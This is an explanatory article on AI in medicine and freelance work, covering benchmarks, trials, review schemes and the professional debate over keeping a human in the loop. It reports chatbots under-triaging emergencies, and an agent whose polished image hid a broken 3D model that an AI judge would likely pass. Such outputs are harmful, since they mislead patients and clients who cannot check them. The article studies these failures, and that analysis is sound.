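# Why complex work and high-stakes advice still seem to need human experts

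## What does it mean to say that AI still needs human experts?

AI systems now match or beat professionals on many tests, and people ask them about their health, legal troubles and money. Medical associations and many researchers still hold that a qualified human should stay involved when the work is complex or a mistake could do serious damage. Most of the argument concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and answer in text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on them. An AI agent is an LLM that can use tools and carry out many steps toward a goal without a person prompting each one. The phrase "still needs human experts" covers at least four different claims about these systems, and a study relevant to one claim may be irrelevant to the others.

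In 2024, two volunteers in an Oxford experiment asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, what to do about a headache. Both were playing the patient in the same written case, a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a type of stroke in which blood floods the space around the brain. Both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested that it might be a migraine and advised rest in a dark, quiet room, according to *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* in Science News. The other wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised going to the emergency room, in a reply that The Star reprinted in *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) presents the pair as an extreme case of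 inconsistency.

### Four claims in one headache

The simplest reading is that the AI's answers are not good enough. For example, a bad headache with a stiff neck and a dislike of light needs urgent attention however the patient phrases it, so a good answer should say so. Researchers test answer quality without a user by giving the system a complete case and comparing its output with an expert's answer. The case is usually a vignette, a short written description that stands in for a real patient. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems.

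Scores depend heavily on which task the benchmark tests. When Bean and colleagues gave three LLMs the full text of ten vignettes, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but chose the right level of care in only 56.3%. Choosing the level of care, called triage, means deciding how urgently a person needs care and where they should get it. (The dark-room reply is an example of under-triage, advice to seek less urgent care than the case requires.) It is hard to know how bad 56.3% is, because the three doctors who wrote the answer key revised each case until they all agreed, and no separate group of doctors took the same test.

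The quality claim is supported if a system that has all the facts does worse than the professionals people would otherwise see, and weakened if the system does as well or better on realistic cases. The comparison has little value unless the judges are blinded, meaning they do not know whether a human or an AI produced the work. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticizes a study of AI in virtual urgent care because the physicians who decided what counted as right were not blinded.

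But the same model gave the other volunteer the right answer, which suggests that the model can give good advice but people cannot get it out or act on it. Someone without training may not know that sudden onset is a classic warning sign of a bleed, although Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford lab, told Science News that nobody knows why the change in wording had such an effect. Testing this explanation requires real users, preferably in a randomized trial, where chance decides who gets the AI, so that the groups should otherwise be alike. The explanation holds if people with the AI do much worse than the AI alone and no better than people without it, as happened in the Oxford trial. It is wrong if ordinary users do as well as the AI alone. Even if it holds, it is weaker evidence that patients need doctors than it seems. The volunteer with the "terrible headache" needed someone to ask how fast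 it came on, but Bean and colleagues point out that an AI for patients would need this interviewing skill too, and nothing in their result rules out building one.

Suppose a chatbot handles nearly every headache correctly. Most headaches are harmless, so "rest in a dark room" is usually fine, but someone for whom that advice is dangerous gets a reply that looks just like everyone else's. This is the claim about hidden errors, which are rare but grave and which the user cannot spot. It needs evidence of how often grave errors occur and, as people tend to forget, evidence that an expert would notice them. Reviewing doctors might let the same mistakes through. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when one's own judgment would have been better. If doctors do miss these mistakes, the rare disaster would be a reason to build a better system or use a different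 kind of check, but would do little to support requiring a doctor's signature.

The last claim is about accountability. If a patient dies at home after following a chatbot's advice, somebody should have to answer for it. A benchmark score cannot refute this, because even a system with a perfect score has no license that can be revoked. The relevant evidence concerns institutions, namely whether a developer or clinic could accept liability for an AI's decisions, whether injured patients would actually be compensated, and whether a doctor who signs off on hundreds of outputs a day can be held accountable in practice. epocrates, a medical reference service, notes that regulation and liability currently assume a supervising human and that reimbursement has no category for care without a clinician. These arrangements show who is accountable today, but not that only a doctor could be.

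### Why the more accurate system can do more harm

The claim about hidden errors is the one that ordinary test scores serve worst, because an accuracy figure counts every mistake the same. What matters to patients is closer to expected harm, the sum over all types of error of how likely each is times how bad it is:

$$E[H] = \sum_i p_i\, s_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of error type $i$ in a given case and $s_i$ is its severity. Suppose two hypothetical systems each advise 1,000 people with headaches, and we assign a severity of 1 to an unnecessary emergency room visit and 100 to a missed brain bleed.

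| Per 1,000 people | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 950 | 900 |
| Needless emergency visits | 40 | 99 |
| Missed bleeds | 10 | 1 |
| Total harm | 40 + 1,000 = 1,040 | 99 + 100 = 199 |

System A is right 95% of the time and System B 90%, yet A does about five times as much harm. The figure of 100 is arbitrary, but A does more harm whenever a missed bleed is more than about 6.6 times as bad as a wasted trip. System B's caution also leads to needless visits, which at national scale could crowd out people who are really ill.

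*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; the current version includes tests from May and June 2026) measured something close to this. It used real requests for advice that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for whether they were appropriate and how badly a patient could be harmed if the advice got them wrong. The study tested 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Their advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test or follow-up, which a benchmark that scores only the diagnosis would not detect. The study measured potential harm rather than observed harm to patients, and the scoring was strict, because the automated grader often counted an action as missing when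 the advice only implied it.

In the same study, Wu and colleagues also scored a policy of doing nothing, and it carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any LLM they tested. Even a system that looks alarming next to a specialist may be preferable to waiting four months to see one. Its expected harm is meaningful only relative to the alternative, which for many people is not an expert.

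### What a clean record proves

Rare errors also defeat ordinary testing by sheer arithmetic. Suppose a chatbot handles 100 headache cases without one serious failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate still reasonably compatible with that run, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes a clean run a 5% fluke. As *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets out for medical trials, that gives

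$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*, explains that the true rate could be as high as 3% after 100 cases with no event, and as high as 0.3% after 1,000. These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far lower. A tester would need about 30,000 cases with no event to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

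Two conditions are easy to miss when applying the rule to AI. The first is that the cases must be independent. Bean and colleagues collected 600 answers from each model, but these were 60 answers to each of ten vignettes, and the 1,100 tasks in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues are 100 core cases plus variations on them. If a system had passed all 1,100 without a severe error, the upper bound on its failure rate across new kinds of patient would be nearer 3% than 0.3%. The second condition is that somebody must have looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper on drug and treatment safety, tells reviewers who find a report of zero events to ask how thorough the search was, how many patients it covered and for how long. A chatbot company that hears of no deaths has usually not checked what happened to its users afterward. Strictly, a new version of a model is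 also a new system, so the count starts again.

### Checking before, checking after, not checking

Since no practical test rules out the one-in-10,000 disaster, it matters a good deal who checks the output in use, and when. Under prior review, a human approves each AI output before it takes effect, which is the strict sense of "human in the loop". Under retrospective review, a human checks all or a sample of the decisions afterwards. With no review, as when someone types symptoms into a chatbot at home, nobody checks the output unless something goes visibly wrong.

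Only prior review could catch the dark-room advice before the patient follows it, and only if the reviewer is alert and quick. Six hours is too long for a patient with a bleed in the brain to wait for a doctor to review an answer, even a correct one. Retrospective review comes too late to help that patient, but is meant to protect later patients by exposing patterns of error.

Sampling weakens it further. Suppose a service gives 10,000 consultations, ten of them contain a grave error, and auditors read a random 500. Each error has a 95% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that the auditors see none of the ten is $0.95^{10}$, about 60%. Wu and colleagues criticize studies that rely on sampled expert review for the same reason. They also doubt that reading every output would solve the problem, because clinicians can't keep up as the volume grows.

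### What AI can do in late 2026

Each of the four claims can hold even though AI is good at medicine. LLMs already achieve nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems*, written by a physician and medical educator, cites an April 2026 study of OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model. In that study, o1 reached 78% accuracy on complex published cases and outperformed experienced doctors at diagnosing actual emergency room patients.

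The same commentary argues that the remaining human advantage is in management, meaning the choice among several reasonable next steps once the diagnosis is known. That advantage may already be shrinking. When Wu and colleagues scored management plans for written cases, the leading LLMs working alone outscored generalist physicians who had help from GPT-5.4 (a 2026 OpenAI model). But the scoring key could not capture what a particular patient wants, which is a large part of what the commentary means by management.

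People are already using AI in medicine, although the question isn't settled. According to Science News, ChatGPT was handling more than 40 million health questions a day by early 2026, and according to Wu and colleagues, 66% of American physicians use LLMs.

### The case for the expert, and the case against

In August 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest professional body of doctors in the United States, set out the defenders' position in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026). The AMA argues that patients will go on relying on physicians for "the synthesis, discernment, and accountability that technology alone cannot" provide, and for a relationship they trust. It does not claim that doctors will always be better at particular tasks, and it rejects the aim of preserving every task they perform today. Accountability is the strongest part of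 this argument because it doesn't depend on benchmark results, while synthesis and discernment are claims about quality that tests can overturn. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, was blunter in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), asking whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room.

The opposing view appeared the same month in *JAMA*, the AMA's own journal. Emanuel and Khosla (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argue that AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They also argue that a human who steps in to correct such a system is likely to make its performance worse. This is plausible because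 reviewers override some right answers as well as correcting wrong ones, and as the system improves, there are fewer wrong answers left to correct. Requiring prior review also limits the AI to as many patients as its reviewers can handle. The people turned away may get nothing, which was the worst option in the study by Wu and colleagues.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since the AMA speaks for the profession whose role is at issue and Khosla is a venture capitalist. The weaker part of the *JAMA* argument is its evidence. Medical Economics reports that some of the comparisons it cites come from simulated exams, where a reviewer's mistakes harm no one. In a reply, *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, urges caution based on medicine's decades of work on quality improvement. Evidence from patients' actual outcomes is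 still scarce, and what exists is also sobering for enthusiasts of AI assistance. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a Kenyan trial with 9,691 patients in which giving clinicians an LLM did not significantly reduce treatment failures.

The two camps also disagree more about rules than about timing. Whyte told Axios that physicians have to be in the loop "as it is today", while Emanuel and Khosla expect superior autonomous AI to be ready for some, maybe many, medical workflows by 2030.

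## How well does AI do work that combines several skills?

Most medical tests of AI check one judgment at a time, such as what is wrong with a patient or how soon they need care. But a lot of paid work needs several skills at once. For example, one client supplied a scanned floor plan, site photos and measurements, and wanted a clean plan with dimensions, furniture layouts and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. That takes drafting, 3D modeling and some taste, and the bathroom's design has to be consistent across all the files. An AI agent could do most of this well and still deliver work the client would refuse to pay for.

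### How the Remote Labor Index works

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested how often AI agents can complete freelance projects like this one from start to finish. Its benchmark, also called the Remote Labor Index (RLI), has 240 projects in 23 categories, including game development, product design, architecture, audio and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, who sold the researchers samples of past work for \$41 on average. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost \$200, but some large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and \$633.

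The researchers left out work that involves talking to a client or working in a team, where agents would probably do worse. They also left out work that evaluators can't easily judge in a web viewer, such as back-end programming, where agents would probably do better. So the score could overestimate or underestimate how well agents do remote work in general.

Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the professional's and give it one of three grades. The lowest grade means a reasonable client would not accept it. The middle grade means it meets the brief as well as the professional's work and a client would accept it, and the top grade means it is also better overall than the professional's. The majority decides the grade, and the automation rate is the share of projects that earn one of the top two grades. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists first, but a design could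 satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

A perfect score is the wrong yardstick for human performance here. Imagine that a second freelancer, exactly as skilled as the first, did all the same projects. If the evaluators called a share $t$ of the pairs equal, each freelancer would win half of the rest, so the second one's "automation rate" would be

$$t + \frac{1-t}{2} = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

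The human figure is 50% if there are no ties and 70% if 40% of the pairs are ties. Ties are probably common, because the middle grade covers any acceptable work that meets the brief equally well, so the real figure is likely to be well above 50%, though it is also likely to be well below 100%.

The evaluators also know which work is the professional's, because it serves as the reference, and this may lower the AI's scores. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of deliverables would agree about 94% of the time just by rejecting nearly everything. I would still trust the early scores, because many of the failures were so crude that I doubt evaluators would disagree much about them.

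### What the first agents got wrong

In the original test in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six of 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each, GPT-5 four, ChatGPT agent three and Gemini 2.5 Pro two. The six projects Manus completed were worth \$1,720 out of a total of about \$144,000, or 1.2%, so it mostly succeeded on the cheaper jobs.

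Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations into four kinds of problem:

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of basic shapes, robotic voice-overs |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | Empty files, unusable formats |
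| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that changes appearance between 3D views |

A deliverable can appear in more than one row, but the shares add up to only 113.7%. If every deliverable in the tally had at least one problem, at most about 14% had more than one recorded. Either most projects failed for a single kind of reason, or evaluators stopped noting problems once they had found a fatal flaw. The second seems quite likely, given the limit of 20 minutes per project.

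Only the last row is clearly about parts that don't fit together. A child-like drawing, for example, would be just as bad if it were all the client wanted. This weakens RLI as evidence that AI fails *because* work combines skills, since the most common problem was that the agents were bad at one of the skills.

Agents succeeded mostly at narrow jobs. They matched or beat the professionals at making sound effects for a retro video game, separating vocals from accompaniment, creating logos and ads, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

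### From 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year

These results are already badly out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, written by the benchmark's makers, reported new scores in mid-2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* added four more in November. The table shows how the best scores changed, with the number of projects calculated from the percentages.

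| Model | Published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
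| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some reports give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, which corresponds to 35 passes out of 218 projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had graded only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* now lists 15.8%, which corresponds to 38 out of 240. Fable 5 probably attempted the other 22 projects later and passed three.

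Scores rose partly because the agents got more time and better tools. The first agents had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review by Brand and Burnham (2026) for the research group Epoch AI. By mid-2026 each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticize its drafts. These changes can't explain the whole rise, though. Claude Opus 4.5 had more time and software than the first agents but scored only about 4%. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as much as Opus 4.8 with the same setup, except that Fable 5 had a larger budget.

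The 41.3% calls for more caution because it comes from Anthropic, which sells the model, and Anthropic's table doesn't name the graders. If an AI did the grading, the score could be too high. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, tuned to pass about as many deliverables from older models as humans did. The judge still passed far more work from newer models than humans had: 17.9% against 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% against 8.3% for Opus 4.8. An error of similar proportion could turn a score in the high teens into 41%.

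The bathroom project shows how such a judge goes wrong. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the new bathroom, but made it with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no textures. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look around, which is one of the things current agents do worst.

I think human evaluators probably graded the projects behind Fable 5.2's 41.3% score. RLI's rules require human grading, and *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), a technology analyst's blog post, credits the data to the benchmark's makers. If so, the jump is too big to be luck. With 240 projects, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 6 percentage points, far less than the 20-point lead over Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by only one project, which is too small a gap to be meaningful. Fable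 5.2 would still fail most projects, but a second human freelancer might also fail a good number of them.

### Why another test shows AI beating professionals

AI scores much higher on GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, than on RLI. OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, picked 44 occupations with a lot of digital work, and had experts write 30 tasks for each. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a price quote as a spreadsheet. Experts then compare the AI's work with a professional's and say which they prefer. In February 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%, so the experts preferred the professional's work in 26%. The best score on RLI at that time was about 4%.

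A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, falls in between. The company Mercor built it from tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Brand and Burnham compared the three:

| | RLI | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Origin | Mostly real freelance projects | Written by experts | Written by experts and refined to be hard for AI |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
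| Typical output | Images, video, audio, 3D models | Office files | Short text answers |
| Files supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files as well |
| Grading | Experts compare with a professional's work | Experts compare with a professional's work | AI checks against a list of facts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74%, including ties | 30% |

Task length doesn't explain these results. RLI projects take about four times as long as GDPval tasks, but APEX-Agents tasks are the shortest of all, and AI did much worse on them than on GDPval. When the Center for AI Safety grouped RLI projects by how long they had taken the professional, success rates were flat or slightly higher for longer projects. Current models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would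 take a person hours.

File types explain more of the difference between results on GDPval and RLI. GDPval mostly involves research and writing, which LLMs are best at, while RLI requires agents to watch, listen and operate graphical software. The agents also had to use less capable alternatives to Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360, which don't run on the Linux desktops they were given. In one early setup, agents relied on a separate AI video generator that often garbled text, and the resulting video counted against them.

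Missing context can't explain the gap between RLI and GDPval, because both supply exactly the files a worker needs, but it may explain why APEX-Agents is hard. One of its tasks is to decide whether the data in a breach counts as personal data under European law, and the relevant documents are mixed in with files about another client and privacy laws from other jurisdictions. The score is difficult to interpret, however, because the task writers deliberately made the tasks harder for AI.

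The grading rules also differ. GDPval experts only judge which piece of work is better, while RLI evaluators decide whether a client would accept it, so one serious defect can get a deliverable rejected even if it is better in every other respect. Brand and Burnham worry that superficial features may sway judges in either benchmark, since outsiders don't know how well the judges imagine themselves as paying customers.

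The way work is graded can greatly change how AI models compare. In Anthropic's November table, a test of office work called AA-Briefcase is scored both by the share of listed requirements met and by an Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons. Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon met nearly the same share of requirements (61.2% and 61.8%), but their Elo ratings were 1800 and 1611. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Opus 5.5 would win about three out of four comparisons between the two.

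The GDPval and APEX-Agents scores in the table are several model generations old. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI has since moved to an internal successor, GDPval v2, which has longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on GDPval v2 than GPT-6 Astra. This gain is evidence of progress, but without a comparison with professionals it doesn't show how close the model is to replacing one.

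### Do small errors add up?

There is a simple argument for why an AI that is good at every part of a project might still fail the whole. Suppose the project has $n$ parts, each part succeeds with probability $p$, and the client rejects everything if any part is bad. If the parts succeed or fail independently, the chance of success is

$$P = p^n$$

If a project has ten parts and an agent has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting them all right is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. So an agent that looks excellent on each skill separately could fail two projects in five. At 99% per part, its chance of getting all ten right rises to about 90%.

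The formula also works backwards, as $p = P^{1/n}$. If every RLI project had ten equally difficult parts, Manus's 2.5% would mean it got each part right 69% of the time. Fable 5's 15.8% would correspond to 83% and Fable 5.2's 41.3% to 92%. The automation rate could therefore rise sixteenfold while the failure rate on each part fell from 31% to 8%. This is one reason a low score on whole projects shouldn't be too reassuring, since the parts can improve for years with little effect on the total before it starts to rise quickly.

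Real projects break all of the formula's assumptions, and mostly in the agent's favor. An agent can go back and fix its mistakes. If it catches and repairs a share $r$ of them, each part succeeds with probability

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,r$$

If an agent catches four out of five of its errors, its success rate on each part rises from 95% to 99%, and its chance of finishing all ten parts rises from 60% to 90%. Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the 2025 failures to agents that couldn't check their own work, especially when checking meant looking or listening. The critic agent in the 2026 setup was meant to fix this. It opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief, and the first agent revised until the critic approved the work or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results, but gives no figure.

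Failures in different parts of a project can also share a cause. If an agent misreads the floor plan, the layouts and the images will all be wrong. If each of ten parts has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed ranges from 50%, if no two ever fail together, to 95%, if they always fail together. Shared causes bring the chance closer to 95%.

Clients also put up with some flaws. If this client would accept one bad part out of ten, and each part has a 95% chance of being good, the chance of success rises to 91%. This depends on which part is bad, though. The client would forgive a slightly dull furniture layout, but not a bathroom that doesn't fit in the apartment.

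A similar calculation applies to the length of tasks. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, popularized a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half of the time. Clients usually need more reliability than that. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour of work, an agent with a 50% horizon of $h$ hours would succeed on a task of $t$ hours with probability $2^{-t/h}$. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would then succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 3.2 hours, and at least 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about nine minutes. These figures come from the assumption of constant risk, not from METR's measurements, but they show why an agent with a long 50% horizon could still need a lot of supervision.

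The Center for AI Safety decided against using time horizons for RLI because success didn't fall as projects got longer. This also counts against the argument that small errors compound, since compounding should make longer projects fail more often, unless they have no more parts than short ones.

I think many RLI failures are better explained by a single part of the project that the agent can barely do. Suppose a project has nine parts that the agent gets right 99% of the time each and one that it gets right 10% of the time. The agent would complete the whole project about 9% of the time, and making the other nine parts perfect would raise this only to 10%. Such a project would usually fail however long or short it was. A project that spans more skills is more likely to include a part like this, so combining skills would still matter, but only until the agent improves at the weak skill.

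There is little direct evidence on this. The jobs that agents did well in 2025, such as separating vocals, mostly need one skill, but they also suit AI in other ways, so we can't tell whether needing only one skill is why agents did them well. RLI scores whole projects, not their separate parts. An experiment could give an agent the professional's finished floor plan and 3D model and ask only for the images, then do the same for each of the other parts, and finally ask for the whole project. If the agent did worse on the whole than its results on the parts would predict, the difference would measure how much combining the parts hurts its performance.

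### Finishing projects and doing a job

Even a very high score on these benchmarks would not show that AI can do a whole job. Brand and Burnham argue that the tasks are too self-contained. The agent receives one complete set of instructions and delivers one set of files. A real worker has to find out what the client wants, respond to feedback, and know the company's policies and what else is happening there. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores highly to change jobs in roughly the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time producing the work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

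In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards Epoch applies to employees. The models had to gather the context themselves. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available points on average. A few weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two newer ones in its title, met the employee standard.

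This is one small organization applying its own standards, so I wouldn't generalize much from it. But it shows how an AI can do most of a task and still not be good enough to replace the person who does it. An employee who regularly delivered two-thirds of a research plan would need a colleague to finish it.

That colleague might still save time by letting the AI go first. Suppose a project takes a professional $H$ hours, the agent succeeds with probability $p$, and checking its work takes $c$ hours. If a failed attempt is worthless, trying the agent first takes $c + (1-p)H$ hours on average, so it saves time whenever

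$$c < pH$$

For the median RLI project of 11.5 hours, Manus would have been worth trying only if the professional could check its work within 17 minutes. That limit rises to 1.8 hours with Fable 5 and, if the score holds up, to 4.7 hours with Fable 5.2. A professional who can repair a failed draft would gain more, but RLI doesn't measure how much, because its agents work without human help.

Running the agent can cost more than it saves. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to \$150 on each project. A 15.8% chance of saving \$200 is worth only about \$32, so an agent that spent close to its limit on a typical project would have lost money.

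Checking AI work may also take longer than the benchmark suggests. RLI evaluators took an average of only 11 minutes per project in 2025, but they could compare the AI's version with the professional's finished one. A client who uses an AI has no professional version to compare, and someone who can't use 3D software would probably have accepted GPT-5.5's picture of the bathroom.

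## How good is AI's medical judgment when tested on its own?

Like a client who can't open a 3D model, a patient reading a chatbot's medical advice can't easily tell whether it is right. It looks professional either way, so it matters a lot how good the advice is before anyone checks it.

AI does very well on diagnosis, and o1's success with emergency room patients is one of several such results. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, compares physicians and AI systems across recent studies and finds that leading LLMs can match or outperform clinicians on selected diagnosis and management tasks. It also warns that most of these studies used simulated vignettes or structured case summaries, which can't establish that the systems are safe or effective for real patients.

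A test based on a written case summary leaves out part of a doctor's job, because someone has already interviewed the patient and decided which facts matter. General-purpose LLMs are considerably less accurate at diagnosis when they have to collect the information themselves, according to automated tests cited in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), a *Nature* paper from Google's medical AI project.

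### AMIE and its first real patients

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a chatbot built on Gemini models that interviews patients itself. It keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and picks its next question to fill gaps in the patient information. In earlier tests with actors playing the patients, AMIE matched or beat primary care doctors, but the doctors had to type their questions, which is not how they normally work.

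In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE on real patients at a Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if someone was at risk of harm, if the AI upset the patient, if its advice could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked. No physician had to stop a chat. The patient's own doctor then received the transcript and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

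Eight weeks after the appointments, three internists read the patients' charts and settled on a final diagnosis for each of the 98 who had attended. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final one in 88 cases (90%). It was among the first three entries in 73 cases and at the top in 55 (56%). Such a list is useful to a doctor who can examine the patient and rule things out, but less useful to someone alone at home.

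The 90% figure may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the final answer was a doctor's judgment. The clinic had sent AMIE's list to the patient's doctor before the visit, and if the list swayed the doctor, AMIE was partly graded against its own answer. AMIE did tend to be more accurate in these cases, but that could also happen if these were mild complaints that went away without testing. Its accuracy was still high in the other 46 cases, where a test had confirmed the diagnosis.

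Physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the doctors', without knowing which were AMIE's. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but the doctors' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. In Google's own summary, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) attribute this to context. AMIE couldn't read the patient's medical record or do a physical exam, and the doctors knew their clinic. An AI that can't examine a patient's abdomen, for example, has more reason to suggest a scan.

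This explanation is reasonable, but the comparison had several limitations. Most of the doctors who returned a survey had read AMIE's interview before seeing the patient, so their plans may have included some of AMIE's work. The study also had only 98 patients, so it could have missed a modest difference in safety. The blinding was imperfect too, since the graders guessed who had written what in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, or about 70% of the times they guessed.

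Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study. The results combine two models that are now old. The team switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 chats because responses were slow.

### What 100 chats without a stop can rule out

If a physician needed to stop none of 100 chats, the true rate of chats needing a stop could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. If AMIE held 10,000 such chats a day, a physician might need to stop up to 300 of them.

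The supervising physicians interjected three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was in the future. None of these incidents met the criteria for stopping a chat, but without a supervisor nobody would have asked the extra question or added the warning.

The 3% also applies only to patients like the ones in the study. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and Brodeur and colleagues excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. No patient in the study needed an emergency referral, so for missed emergencies the number of test cases is zero. The formula for a clean run then gives

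$$(1-p)^0 = 1$$

for every possible failure rate $p$. In other words, AMIE would have had a perfect record on emergencies even if it missed all of them.

Collecting enough emergencies would take a much larger trial. If one urgent care patient in 50 needed the emergency room, researchers would have to follow about 5,000 patients to see 100 emergencies. Even if AMIE caught every one, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 3%.

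### Four vignettes behind a 52% failure rate

Written cases are a quicker way to test how AI handles emergencies. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes such a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers at the New York hospital system wrote 60 cases, and three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each one was. The researchers collected 960 answers by testing each case in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone played the symptoms down, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as having no insurance.

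ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, a result that made headlines. In one asthma case, it listed early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. Its alerts directing people to a suicide crisis line were also inconsistent, appearing more reliably in lower-risk cases than when the user described a specific plan for self-harm.

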